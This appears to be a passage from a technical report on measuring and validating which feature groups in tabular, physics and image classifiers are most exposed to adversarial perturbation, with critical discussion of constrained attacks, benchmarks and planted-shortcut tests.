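In the ten-feature example under ℓ∞, freezing three of B's features reduces its score from 9ε to 6ε. B's share falls from 3/4 to 2/3, and A's share rises from 1/4 to 1/3 although A's score stays at 3ε. Under ℓ2, B's score falls from 3ε to 2.45ε and its share falls from 1/2 to 2/5.

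An attacker can change the values in some columns in only one direction. In one dataset of botnet traffic, for example, an attacker can add connections but can't remove any. For such columns, the sign of the slope matters as well as its size. If x₁ could only increase, A's score would be zero, because raising x₁ raises the margin.

Suppose feature i may fall by at most aᵢ and rise by at most bᵢ. To first order, it contributes aᵢgᵢ to its group's score if its slope gᵢ is positive, and bᵢ|gᵢ| if the slope is negative. Both limits are zero for a frozen feature. They can differ between inputs, since a laboratory value at the bottom of its permitted range can't go any lower. The same group may therefore be vulnerable for one patient but not for another.

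### Categories jump

Suppose a linear margin has weights of 2, 1.5 and 1 on the one-hot columns for three types of hospital admission. Switching a patient from the first type to the third lowers the margin by 1, but no switch lowers the margin for a patient who already has the third type. The absolute slopes add up to 4.5 for both patients.

Adding 5 to each weight and subtracting 5 from the model's constant term leaves every valid prediction unchanged, because exactly one of the three columns equals 1. The most damaging switch still lowers the margin by 1, but the absolute slopes now add up to 19.5. The gradient score of a one-hot group is therefore partly arbitrary. A better score is the largest fall in the margin over all possible switches, which takes one forward pass per alternative level. Testing several categorical features together takes more computation, since five features with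 four levels each have 1,024 combinations.

A switch is also hard to fit into a numerical budget. If columns run from 0 to 1, a switch has size 1 under ℓ∞ and 1.41 under ℓ2. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 rules out every switch, while a budget of 1 allows them all but also lets every numerical column on the same scale vary over its whole range. The threat model should therefore limit switches separately, for example by how hard each field is to falsify.

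Some switches also change the correct answer. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing a loan applicant from employed to unemployed. This alters only one field but may make rejection the right decision. A high score for employment status wouldn't necessarily mean the model is flawed.

### Columns computed from other columns

Suppose x₁₀ in the ten-feature example must equal x₁ + x₂. An attacker who changes x₁ by one unit then also changes x₁₀ by one unit, so the effective slope of x₁ is 3 + 1 = 4. Likewise, the effective slope of x₂ is 1 + 1 = 2. The total, x₁₀, has no score of its own because the attacker can't set it separately.

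Group A's ℓ∞ score rises from 3ε to 4ε. Group B loses the ε that came from x₁₀ but gains ε through x₂, so its score stays at 9ε. A's share of the combined score rises from 25% to 31%, even though the total, x₁₀, is in group B.

The chain rule gives a column's effective slope for any differentiable rule. It is the column's own slope plus, for each column computed from it, the computed column's slope multiplied by its rate of change with respect to the original column. These terms can cancel. If the total had a slope of −3 instead of 1, changing x₁ wouldn't affect the margin, but the plain gradient would still give A a score of 3ε.

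The calculation so far lets the total change by up to 2ε. If the budget also limits the change in the total to ε, x₁ and x₂ can't both fall by ε. An attacker can still lower the margin by 4ε through A alone or 9ε through B alone, but only by 11ε through both. Changing one group now leaves less of the allowed change in the total for the other, even though the margin is linear and the norm is ℓ∞.

Other rules make groups depend on each other. A loan applicant's open accounts can't exceed their total accounts, so when the two numbers are equal, an attacker can't raise the first without raising the second. If the two columns are in different groups, an attack on open accounts alone may fail while an attack on both succeeds. A gap between the sum of the group sensitivities and the sensitivity of the whole input can therefore come from the rules as well as from the model.

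### A gradient attack that follows the rules

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) presents an attack on neural networks that takes all these rules into account. The attack turns each relation between columns into a penalty that is zero when the relation holds and grows with the size of the violation. The penalty for a ≤ b is max(0, a − b), and the penalty for a = b is |a − b|. If a loan must last 36 or 60 months, the penalty is the distance from its term to the nearer of the two.

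The gradient part of the attack, CAPGD, extends projected gradient descent:

1. Start once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss minus the penalties.
3. Take a step that increases this objective, keeping some of the previous step's direction, and bring the row back within the budget.
4. Recalculate any column that an equality rule defines from other columns.
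5. At set checkpoints, halve the step length if the objective has stopped improving reliably.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, and keep the row with the highest objective.

The full attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first. If that fails, it runs MOEVA, a slower genetic search that needs no gradients. An attack succeeds only if the final row changes the prediction, stays within the budget and satisfies every rule.

Simonetto and colleagues tested five types of network on four datasets, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They attacked only rows from the critical class, such as phishing addresses and rejected loans. The table shows the accuracy of one network, VIME, under each attack, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack. CPGD is an earlier gradient attack that uses penalties but shortens its steps on a fixed schedule.

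| Dataset | Relations between columns | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 14 | 92.5% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% | 49.5% |
| Loans | 10 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| Intensive-care survival | 30 | 72.3% | 71.5% | 51.4% | 59.4% | 50.3% |
| Botnet traffic | 360 | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% |

CAA gave the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset. Recalculating the computed columns made a clear difference only on the loan data, where it lowered VIME's accuracy under CAPGD from 17.9% to 2.6%.

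On the botnet data, CAPGD failed against all five networks. With 100 rounds of genetic search, CAA reduced the RLN network's accuracy only from 97.8% to 94.0%, so RLN looked robust. With 1,000 rounds, its accuracy fell to zero and VIME's to 0.2%. For these two networks, the rules had made the vulnerability harder to find without removing it. Two other networks stayed at about 95%, either because they are robust or because the search was still too weak. For groups bound by many rules, it therefore helps to check whether a longer search changes the ranking.

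Simonetto and colleagues attacked whole rows and didn't score groups. Their method could measure a group's sensitivity if it froze every column outside the group that an attacker can set directly. It would still have to update computed columns outside the group, because freezing a total would keep the sum of its parts from changing.

Their paper lists eight earlier attacks or families of attacks and reports that none of them handles relations between columns. But *TabAttackBench* says that one of the eight does preserve such relations, as does FENCE, an attack on security data that the list omits. The gap was therefore probably smaller than the list suggests. Later benchmarks differ in how they treat constraints. TabularBench discards adversarial rows that violate them, according to Dyrmishi and colleagues. *TabAttackBench* describes CAPGD, but the five attacks it tests come from image research.

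### Image attacks on tables

*TabAttackBench* ran five attacks on four models (logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and two transformers) and 11 datasets, three of which contain categorical features. FGSM, BIM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks under ℓ∞, and BIM is essentially PGD without the random start. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack are minimum-norm attacks under ℓ2.

The benchmark also measured how noticeable the changes were, using their ℓ2 size, the number of columns changed, how often the changed row was a statistical outlier, and how far columns moved relative to their usual variation. On the Adult dataset, the three fixed-budget attacks turned nearly every row into an outlier, compared with 20% to 46% of rows for DeepFool and 14% to 34% for Carlini-Wagner. DeepFool usually combined a high success rate with changes that were hard to notice. Carlini-Wagner's changes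 were also hard to notice, but they often failed to change the prediction.

This comparison favours DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The other attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and tend to use most of it even when a much smaller change would have worked. The benchmark also combines its four measures with a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest value, so an attack can get a good overall score by being subtle on one measure and obvious on the other three.

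In Adult, 99 of the 105 columns encode categories. Against the neural networks, PGD changed about half of these columns, while the other attacks changed at most 1%. PGD's random start is a more likely explanation than the one in *TabAttackBench*, which suggests that PGD's projection step helps it to handle categories. BIM has no random start, and it left these columns alone. Random noise pushes about half of the columns that equal 0 below 0, and clipping them to the valid range would return them to 0. The other half would keep small positive values that don't correspond to any category. Neither PGD's result nor BIM's shows how switching a category would affect the prediction.

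The paper also reports that PGD's changes to Adult had an average ℓ2 size of 4.42 against one of the networks. Changing 105 columns by at most 0.3 each can't produce an ℓ2 size above 3.07, so either PGD used a larger budget than the paper gives or the reported size is wrong.

Some attacks also succeeded less often as their budget grew. BIM's success rate against one transformer fell from 100% to about 40% on a physics dataset, although true sensitivity can never fall when the budget increases. Taking more but smaller steps removed this drop. If groups have different budgets, the same step settings can therefore work well for one group and badly for another.

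### Gradients and SHAP values in a phishing detector

In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) trained one small network to recognize phishing websites from 30 features and another to detect malicious network traffic from 42. For each network, they compared a ranking of the features by mean absolute loss gradient with a ranking by SHAP drift, which is the mean absolute change in a feature's SHAP value when an attack changes the input. They computed both rankings from 256 test rows per dataset.

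They report that features with steep gradients also have high drift, but the features they name for the phishing model don't overlap. InsecureForms, NumDash and FrequentDomainNameMismatch stand out for their gradients, while two features that measure external links and resources have the highest drift. They give no correlation between the gradient and drift rankings, so the evidence that the two agree is weak.

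In a linear model with independent features, the two rankings would be identical under FGSM. The attack changes every feature by ε, so each SHAP value changes by ε times the absolute value of that feature's coefficient. Any disagreement would have to come from nonlinearity, correlated inputs or errors in estimating the SHAP values.

Drift would be more useful for attribution if it were signed. The signed changes in SHAP values add up to the change in output that the attack caused, so summing them within each group would divide that effect among the groups. Absolute changes don't add up to it, because increases and decreases no longer cancel.

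FGSM with a budget of 0.3 standard deviations reduced the phishing model's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.30, while PGD, normally the stronger attack, reduced it only to 0.72. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to how projection interacts with feature scaling. A simpler explanation is that PGD took 10 steps of 0.01, so it could move each feature by at most 0.1.

More importantly for the ranking, the attacks could change every feature freely. Judging by its name, InsecureForms is a yes-or-no feature. Such a feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so switching it takes a change of at least two standard deviations. A valid attack with a budget of 0.3 couldn't change it, so enforcing the constraints could move InsecureForms from near the top of the ranking to the bottom. Rajhans and Khawarey defend their threat model as a realistic upper bound on what an attacker can do. Ignoring the constraints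 gives an upper bound on the sensitivity of the whole input, but it doesn't preserve the order of the features.

### Budgets based on measurement uncertainty

One way to set a separate budget for each feature is to base it on measurement error. Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026) did this in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, which studied classifiers of simulated particle collisions. In the first of their three tasks, a network used 12 features to distinguish collisions that produce pairs of top quarks from those that produce pairs of W bosons. They set the uncertainty σᵢ to 2% of the value for momentum and 0.1% for angles, and didn't allow electric charge to change.

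The attack could change each feature by at most 3σᵢ, so a momentum of 100 with σᵢ = 2 could change by at most 6. The attack was also penalized for large or one-sided changes and for visibly altering any feature's distribution across the dataset. For the first task, a second network trained to distinguish altered collisions from the originals did no better than chance.

The table shows how much the attacks reduced performance. "Signal kept" is the fraction of wanted events that the network accepts when it rejects a fixed fraction of unwanted events. AUC is the probability that the network scores a random wanted event above a random unwanted one.

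| Task | Signal kept, before and after | AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Top-quark pairs or W pairs | 60.0%, 58.0% | 0.842, 0.815 |
| Quark jets or gluon jets | 79.4%, 78.1% | 0.704, 0.692 |
| High or low missing energy | 49.0%, 48.0% | 0.668, 0.658 |

Flek and colleagues conclude that simple threshold rules are less sensitive because the attacks barely affected them. But they built the attacks from the networks' gradients, and a fair comparison would require attacks aimed at the rules themselves. For example, the rule for top quarks requires the strongest jet to have a momentum above 60 GeV, so a 6% decrease could take any jet between 60 and 63.8 GeV below the threshold.

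The smallest network lost the most performance, and Flek and colleagues suggest this was because it relied on only a few features. This is plausible, but the three tasks also differ in data, inputs and budgets.

The study did not score individual features, but to first order, a group's score under these limits is the sum of 3σᵢ|gᵢ| over its features, so the chosen uncertainties can determine the ranking. In the missing-energy task, the uncertainty was set to 4% for momentum in one direction across the beam and 0.1% for momentum at right angles to it, to avoid distorting the momentum balance. If the network responded equally to both, the first would score about 40 times as high as the second at equal momentum, solely because of the difference in uncertainty.

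The budgets for angles cause a similar problem. Each budget is proportional to the angle, so an angle near zero can hardly change. But for the angle around the beam, the zero direction is arbitrary, so rotating the coordinate system would change which collisions look vulnerable.

A hospital could similarly set the budget for each laboratory test from its known measurement error. The scores would then show which feature groups could change a prediction through ordinary measurement error. They wouldn't put an upper limit on the effect of a deliberate attack, because an attacker who can edit the record can enter a much larger change.

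## How can a group ranking be checked?

Nobody can compute the true sensitivities of a large network, so a ranking of its input groups can't be compared with the correct one. We can only test whether it has the properties a correct ranking would have. The tests below run roughly from weakest to strongest. Most of the published ones come from work on explaining predictions, so they provide weaker evidence about adversarial sensitivity than they seem to.

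### Randomizing the weights

A score that describes a trained network should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced the weights of image classifiers with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each method's scores before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared each method's scores for it with those for a network trained on the true labels.

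Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, gave nearly the same scores however many layers were randomized. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Passing the weight-randomization test shows only that a method's scores depend on the network. A method that turned the weights into arbitrary numbers would also pass. Failing can be misleading too, because the result can depend on how the scores are compared. For integrated gradients, the ranking by absolute score stayed similar as the weights were randomized, but the correlation between signed scores dropped to zero almost at once. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than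 ignoring the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the task. For example, guided backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label.

Another problem is that group scores depend on group size. In the ten-feature example, a random network would also rank group B first under ℓ∞, because B has more features. The ranking would therefore stay the same after randomization, even though every slope had changed. Comparing the average slope per feature avoids this, because it favors A in the original model and neither group, on average, in a random one.

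### Removing features and retraining

Another test removes the top-ranked features, trains a new network without them and records how much accuracy falls. Retraining is used because a network may fail on inputs with features blanked out simply because it has never seen such inputs. But Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that the retrained network is no longer the one whose scores are being checked.

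Removing a group of features and retraining the model can't check a ranking of adversarial sensitivity, because this test measures how much information about the label only that group carries. An attacker can exploit a group even if other features carry the same information. For example, suppose the margin is 5x₁ − 4x₂, where x₂ is always a copy of x₁ in the data. Perturbing x₁ changes the margin more than perturbing x₂ by the same amount, yet removing x₁ and retraining doesn't reduce accuracy, because the new model gets the same information from x₂.

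Katakam ran the test on two tabular datasets, Adult (predicting income) and Credit (predicting default on credit-card debt). For each of five methods, he averaged the scores over the training data, replaced the top 5% to 50% of features with their means, retrained from scratch and computed the area under the accuracy curve. A lower area means a better ranking. He also compared the methods on three synthetic tasks with known answers, each with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. In the interaction task, the class scores were x₁x₂ + x₃, x₄x₅ + x₆ and x₁x₄ + x₂x₅, plus noise, so 14 features were irrelevant. He defined a feature's true attribution as the formula's slope with respect to that feature times the feature's distance from its mean.

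The table gives each method's average rank correlation with the true attributions (higher is better) and its area in the retraining test (lower is better), over four seeds. LIME fits a simple linear model around each input.

| Method | Linear task | Sparse nonlinear task | Interaction task | Retraining, Adult | Retraining, Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
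| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Input times gradient | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |

Unlike the synthetic tasks, the retraining test barely separates the methods. No two methods differ by more than 0.010 on either dataset, and LIME ranks first on Credit despite being by far the worst on the interaction task. Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features in the real data. A simpler explanation is that the test had little to measure. The original network was 81.5% accurate on Adult, so a ranking whose removal did no damage would score 0.4075. The best method scored 0.3940, which is an average accuracy of 78.8% with up to half of the features removed. On Credit, the original accuracy was 77.4%, slightly below that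 of predicting that nobody defaults. Including a random ranking would have shown how much of the 0.010 difference is meaningful.

The synthetic benchmark has a different weakness because its correct answers come from the formula that generated the data, which may not be what the network learned. On the two nonlinear tasks, the networks fitted their training data perfectly, including the label noise, and they may have used irrelevant features to do it. If so, a method that correctly reported the networks' use of those features would get a lower score.

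### Repeating the ranking

A ranking that changes from run to run can't support a decision, but the meaning of the change depends on what varied between runs. If different random starts of the same attack on the same network give different rankings, the attack isn't finding the largest falls and needs more steps or restarts. If networks trained with different seeds give different rankings, each ranking may be correct for its own network, particularly when the inputs are correlated. Rankings at two budgets may differ because the true order changes with the budget, as it does for the margin with the small, rapid ripple.

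The result of repeating a ranking on nearby inputs also depends on how those inputs are chosen. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) found that perturbations designed to disturb an explanation rearranged the most important features of CIFAR-10 images more than random noise did. Testing with noise alone can therefore make a ranking look more stable than it is.

Three budgets are often too few to show whether a group's response is linear. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, studied autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short code and then reconstruct it. They shifted each group of features by 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations, measured how far the code moved, and fitted a line to the three responses. The fit had an R² above 0.96, which they take as a sign of an approximately linear response.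 But a response that grows with the square root of the shift would have an R² of 0.99 on the same three points. At a shift of 0.5, a group that responds this way could rank above one whose response is proportional to the shift, yet rank below it at 2.

Even perfect stability is weak evidence. Ranking the groups by their number of features gives the same answer every time.

### Comparing the scores with attacks

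The most direct test is to attack the network through each group and compare the damage with the scores. A gradient score predicts that the margin will fall by ε‖g_G‖_q, so one can compare sizes as well as order. Measuring a fall of 0.29 where the score predicted 0.30 is much better evidence than finding two groups in the right order.

Checking a gradient score with a gradient attack is partly circular. PGD from the unchanged input takes its first step using the same gradient that produced the score, and at a small budget the resulting drop in margin nearly equals the predicted drop. Agreement therefore shows little except that the code is consistent. The score and the attack can also both be wrong. For the margin min(10a, 1) + b at a = 0.2, both rank b above a because the gradient with respect to a is zero, although a is the more exploitable feature at a budget of 0.3.

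The remedy is an attack that doesn't use gradients, such as differential evolution or a genetic search. The search in the heat-exchanger study used only the models' outputs, so its close agreement with the Jacobian column norms independently supported those norms.

Gradient-free attacks have their own bias against large groups. Suppose an attacker tries 10,000 random combinations of +ε and −ε on a linear margin. A group of nine features with slopes of 1 has only 512 combinations, so the attacker will almost certainly find the best one, which lowers the margin by 9ε. With 900 such features, the best of the 10,000 tries would typically lower the margin by about 115ε, although 900ε is possible. Evolutionary searches do better than random guessing, but they also need more model runs as a group grows. Since every attack gives a lower bound on the largest possible fall in the margin, the best estimate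 for a group is the largest fall that any attack has found.

Other tests are circular in less obvious ways. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) score a visual concept, such as a smile, by hiding it in photographs and recording how much the classifier's output changes. They computed the "ground truth" for their main comparison in nearly the same way, by blacking out the concept with more accurate outlines. Their method matched this ground truth far better than rival methods did. They acknowledge that the similarity between the two procedures might inflate the result, so they added a test with a planted answer.

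A proof can replace part of the comparison for one kind of model. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) deals with ensembles whose members each receive a random subset of the features and vote. An attacker who changes a few features can affect only the votes of members that receive at least one of them. To change the outcome, the attacker has to change many of those votes, which tends to raise the changed features' importance scores. The paper derives a minimum number of changed features that must appear among the top-ranked ones. This guarantee helps to find features an attacker has already changed, but it doesn't rank the features an attacker could change next.

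### Protecting the top group and attacking again

If the ranking is meant to guide which group to secure, one can test it by freezing the top group and attacking through the rest. A successful attack should then need a larger perturbation than when any other group is frozen. Hsieh and colleagues apply this test to rankings of single features by plotting Robustness-S curves for the features outside the top-ranked set.

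After a group is protected, the attack has to be rerun on the remaining features. Just undoing the changes to the protected group in the old adversarial inputs overstates the benefit of protection, because an attacker would use the freed budget on other features. In the ten-feature example with a margin of 2 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.7, the best attack on all the features lowers the margin by 2.97, half of it through A. Undoing the changes to A leaves a fall of 1.48, which is less than the margin, so protecting A seems to stop the attack. But an attacker who uses the whole budget on B lowers the margin by 2.1, which still flips the prediction.

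*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports an experiment close to this replay. For four standard attacks, masking a few features with high attribution changed the network's decision on adversarial inputs but usually not on natural ones. This could help detect those attacks, but it doesn't show that securing the masked features would have prevented them, because the attacks could not adapt.

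A good result in the protection test shows that securing the group helps against the attacks tried. A poor result doesn't prove that the group's sensitivity score was wrong, because an attacker may be able to use another group instead, as with the margin 1 + min(a, b), which can be lowered through either a or b. Freezing pairs of groups will reveal such substitutes.

### Few groups make weak evidence

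If a gradient score and a gradient-free attack rank four groups in the same order, the agreement could be due to chance. Four groups have 24 possible orders, so a random ranking would match perfectly once in 24 tries, or about 4% of the time. A near match is weaker evidence, because a random ranking of four groups reaches a rank correlation of 0.8 or better once in six tries. The chance of a perfect match falls from one in six with three groups to one in 40,320 with eight.

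New networks trained on different data give more independent evidence about a group ranking, and so do new datasets with other groups. Testing on more inputs doesn't replace these checks. In a linear model, the ranking is the same at every input, so agreement on 1,000 inputs counts as only one agreement.

Another control is to reassign the features to groups at random, keeping the group sizes, and recompute the scores. Roy and colleagues did this in their study of 75 autoencoders (five designs, five datasets and three seeds), with three to five groups per dataset. For the Adult dataset, the groups were demographics, education, employment and finances. They scored each number in the network's code from 0 (responds equally to every group) to 1 (responds to a single group), then repeated this for 10 random reassignments.

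The real groups averaged 0.099 and the random groups 0.080. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the most responsive parts of the code, they averaged 0.138 and 0.097. The real groups scored higher in every dataset and design, and the paper concludes that they capture genuine structure. This consistency supports the conclusion, but random groups of the same sizes still reached 81% of the real groups' score on the first measure and 70% on the second. Without the random groups for comparison, a reader would have attributed the whole score to the meaning of the real groups. Ten reassignments are also few for any one network, because groups that were no better than random would still beat all 10 by chance one time in 11.

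In tabular data, if the reassignment scatters the one-hot columns of a single categorical variable over several groups, the real groups may do better than the reassigned ones only because they keep each variable's columns together. Moving all of a variable's columns together avoids this.

Applied to adversarial sensitivity, the control separates the effect of a group's size from the effect of its steepness. In the ten-feature example, group B has an ℓ∞ score of 9ε, three times that of A. The other nine possible groups of nine features all contain x₁ and score 11ε, so B, although ranked first, is the least sensitive group of its size. A defender may still want to secure B first, but its features are not unusually sensitive.

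### Planted shortcuts

The strongest tests use a model whose important features are known in advance. Yang and colleagues add a backdoor to an image classifier by retraining it on data in which some images carry a small trigger pattern and a false label, so that the trigger controls the prediction. An attribution method should then pick out the trigger. To check this, they replace the pixels it ranks highest with those of the clean image and see whether the prediction recovers. The network stays the same during the test, and it has seen inputs with the trigger in training.

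Tokas and colleagues added a shortcut to photographs, a colored block with one color per class. They varied the fraction of training images with the block from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 and trained a separate classifier for each fraction. As more images contain the block, the classifier can rely less on the rest of the image, so the scores of real concepts should fall. To measure reliance on the block, they compared accuracy on validation images with and without it. The average size of their method's concept scores had a correlation with this measure of 0.85 on face photographs and 0.82 on everyday scenes. For TCAV, the best-known rival method, the correlations were 0.27 and −0.42. Two versions of another method had strong positive correlations on faces and strong negative ones on scenes.

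(One passage in the paper mentions four fractions instead of 11, but the reported p-values fit 11.) The test shows whether a method detects that a network has stopped using real concepts, but it doesn't test a ranking. Averaging over 26 concepts for faces, or 103 for scenes, discards their order, so a method could get a correlation of 0.85 however it ranked them.

In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attribution to two groups, an image and a text. Each input paired a colored digit with a text record containing an unrelated number. They trained one classifier to report only the digit and another to report only the number, so they knew which group mattered to each. Their own method, CMA, searches for edits to the image and text that change the prediction, then restores the original image or text to see how much of the score comes back. The table shows how often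 each of five methods gave the right group the higher score on 100 inputs per classifier.

| Method | Image classifier | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | 100% | 100% |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7% | 40% |
| Input times gradient | 94.3% | 12% |
| MM-SHAP | 28% | 97% |

A test of a group ranking should plant the answer in each group in turn, because a biased method can look valid if the answer is planted only in the group it favors. Input times gradient looked excellent on the image classifier, but it assigned 77% of the total to the image even when the classifier used only the text. MM-SHAP was biased toward the text.

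They also planted rare shortcuts. In the digit data, a 3×3-pixel marker in a corner signalled the digit 0 in 2% of inputs, and a line of text revealed the label in another 2%. In a set of 2,182 chest X-ray studies, a hospital marker signalled an abnormal result in 6%. CMA flagged inputs whose split between image and text was unusual. It ranked a shortcut input as more unusual than an ordinary one with probability 0.987 for the digits and 1.000 for the X-rays, though InterSHAP did about as well (0.985 and 1.000). CMA was much better than the other methods at locating the image shortcuts. The overlap between its edits and the marker, as a fraction of their combined area, was 0.97 for the digits and 0.84 for the X-rays, while the other methods reached at most 0.56 and 0.15.

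These numbers come from few inputs. The test pools began with 15 inputs of each kind for the digits and 10 for the X-rays. The researchers then kept only the shortcut inputs on which the classifier had followed the shortcut. The method also relies on the shortcut being rare, since a common one would look normal.

All three designs test whether a method finds the features that determined the output, which can differ from the features an attacker could exploit with a small change. Input times gradient had no overlap with the image markers, so it clearly failed to explain those predictions. But removing a marker is a large change to nine pixels. If the classifier's output hardly responds to slight changes in the marker, a low score for it could be correct under a budget of a few percent per pixel. Validating a ranking of adversarial sensitivity requires planting a vulnerability of known size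 under a stated threat model.

### Planting a known vulnerability

No published study appears to have done this for groups of features, but duplicated columns make it fairly easy. For a two-class network and an ℓ∞ budget:

1. Add two columns, c₁ and c₂, to every group. In every record, both hold the same value, such as a copy of one of the group's measurements. The network ignores them.
2. Choose a group G and add k(c₁ − c₂) to the margin, using G's two columns.
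3. Compute the group scores before and after this change.
4. Repeat for every group, for several values of k and for several trained networks.

Because c₁ and c₂ always agree, the new term is zero on every record and no prediction changes. But an attacker who controls G can now lower c₁ by ε and raise c₂ by ε, which lowers the margin by an extra 2kε, so G's sensitivity rises by exactly 2kε at every input. The sensitivity of every other group stays the same, since the new term doesn't depend on those groups' features.

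In the ten-feature example, planting k = 4 in group A raises its sensitivity from 3ε to 11ε, while B's stays at 9ε, so a valid ranking must move A above B. Scores computed by sampling each group's values jointly from the data don't change, because the copies are equal in every sample. Contribution scores such as input times gradient also stay the same if they are summed within the group, because the two columns' contributions cancel.

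Gradient scores pass automatically, since the planted term is linear. Testing them fairly takes a vulnerability that the gradient can't see. One can instead subtract

k · max(0, |c₁ − c₂| − t)

from the margin, which a small ReLU network can compute exactly. (In a two-class network, this makes inputs predicted as one class more vulnerable and those predicted as the other less so, so the test should use only the more vulnerable ones.) The term does nothing until the copies differ by more than t. It then adds k(2ε − t) to the group's sensitivity. With k = 10 and t = 0.1 in group A, the true order depends on the budget:

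| Budget | Sensitivity of A | Sensitivity of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

The gradient score and PGD started from the unchanged input both rank B first at both budgets, but a random start within a budget of 0.1 has a one in four chance of landing where the new term has a nonzero gradient. Planting this term therefore tests the attacks as well as the scores, so the check is no longer circular.

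Planting in every group also helps when there are few groups. With four groups, a method that picked a group at random would be right for all four plants only once in 256 tries, and a method that always picked the same group would be right for only one of the four.

A hand-built term is more separate from the rest of the computation than anything a network learns, so a method that finds it may still miss learned vulnerabilities. A more realistic test adapts Yang and colleagues' backdoor by confining the trigger to one group and making it small enough to fit the budget. The trigger's success rate on new records gives a lower bound on how often an attacker can flip the prediction through that group. But retraining the network to plant the backdoor can also change the other groups' sensitivities, so one has to attack them all again to find the correct order.

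## Does a high score show that the model depends on the group?

Planted duplicate columns can make group A the most sensitive group, even though the model uses A exactly as before on ordinary records. A ranking can therefore accurately reflect what an attacker can do and still mislead someone who reads it as a list of what the model bases its predictions on.

### Measuring dependence

Dependence, unlike sensitivity, concerns changes across the range found in the data. To measure it for a two-class model, let m be the score of one fixed class minus the score of the other. Take two random records, x and x′, copy all of G's values from x′ into x, and compare the outputs:

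D(G) = ½ · average of [ m(x) − m(x with G's values from x′) ]².

Copying the values together preserves the relations within the group. If the groups are independent, D(G) divided by the variance of m is the group's total Sobol index. In the ten-feature example, D is 9 for both A and B.

Like other measures based on independent sampling, D includes responses to combinations of values that never occur when groups are correlated. For the earlier margin 5x₁ − 4x₂, with two identical columns of variance 1, copying x₁ alone gives a D of 25, while copying both columns gives 1. D is therefore worth computing both for a group alone and for the group together with its close correlates.

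A model can also depend on a group that does not help it predict the outcome. For example, a network that has memorized noisy labels may respond strongly to a column unrelated to the outcome. To claim that the model uses a group as evidence, one also has to show that replacing the group's values with another record's makes the predictions less accurate. Permutation importance measures this loss of accuracy.

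### The steps from sensitivity to dependence

A successful attack through G establishes that some small change to G's values lowers the margin at the attacked inputs. Concluding that the model depends on G takes three more premises:

- In ordinary data, the group's values vary in the direction of the attack.
- The output keeps moving as the change grows to the size of ordinary variation, instead of levelling off or turning back.
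- Most other inputs respond in the same way.

Concluding that the model uses G as evidence takes a further premise, that whatever the attack alters helps to predict the label.

A linear model with independent features satisfies the three premises about dependence, but the two rankings can still differ, as they do for the ten-feature model under ℓ∞.

In a nonlinear model, sensitivity and dependence can occur in any combination. Suppose the margin is a constant plus

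8a + 0.1 sin(100b) + 3·min(1, max(−1, 100c)) + 0.01d,

where the four features are independent and standard normal, and each forms its own group. The table uses a budget of 0.01.

| Group | Fall in margin through the group | Dependence, D | Sensitivity | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.08 | 64 | High | High |
| b | 0.06 on average | 0.005 | High | Low |
| c | 0 at about 99% of inputs | 9 | Low | High |
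| d | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | Low | Low |

Feature b has the small, rapid ripple of the earlier sine example. Feature c adds −3 when it is negative and +3 when it is positive, and the whole change happens within 0.01 of zero. The attacker can reach this jump at only about 1% of inputs, but there the margin can fall by as much as 3. A yes-or-no column in a hospital record behaves similarly.

For features like these, a low mean squared slope over the data rules out high dependence, by the Poincaré inequality. Feature c is consistent with this because its mean squared slope is above 700, even though its slope is zero almost everywhere.

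### Attacks on patterns that predict the label

The main evidence for inferring dependence from sensitivity comes from image classifiers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks succeed because networks learn patterns that predict the label but are easy to alter. They call these patterns "features", meaning any function of the whole image, such as how furry it looks. This report uses "pattern" instead, to avoid confusion with input features. One group of pixels may contribute to many patterns.

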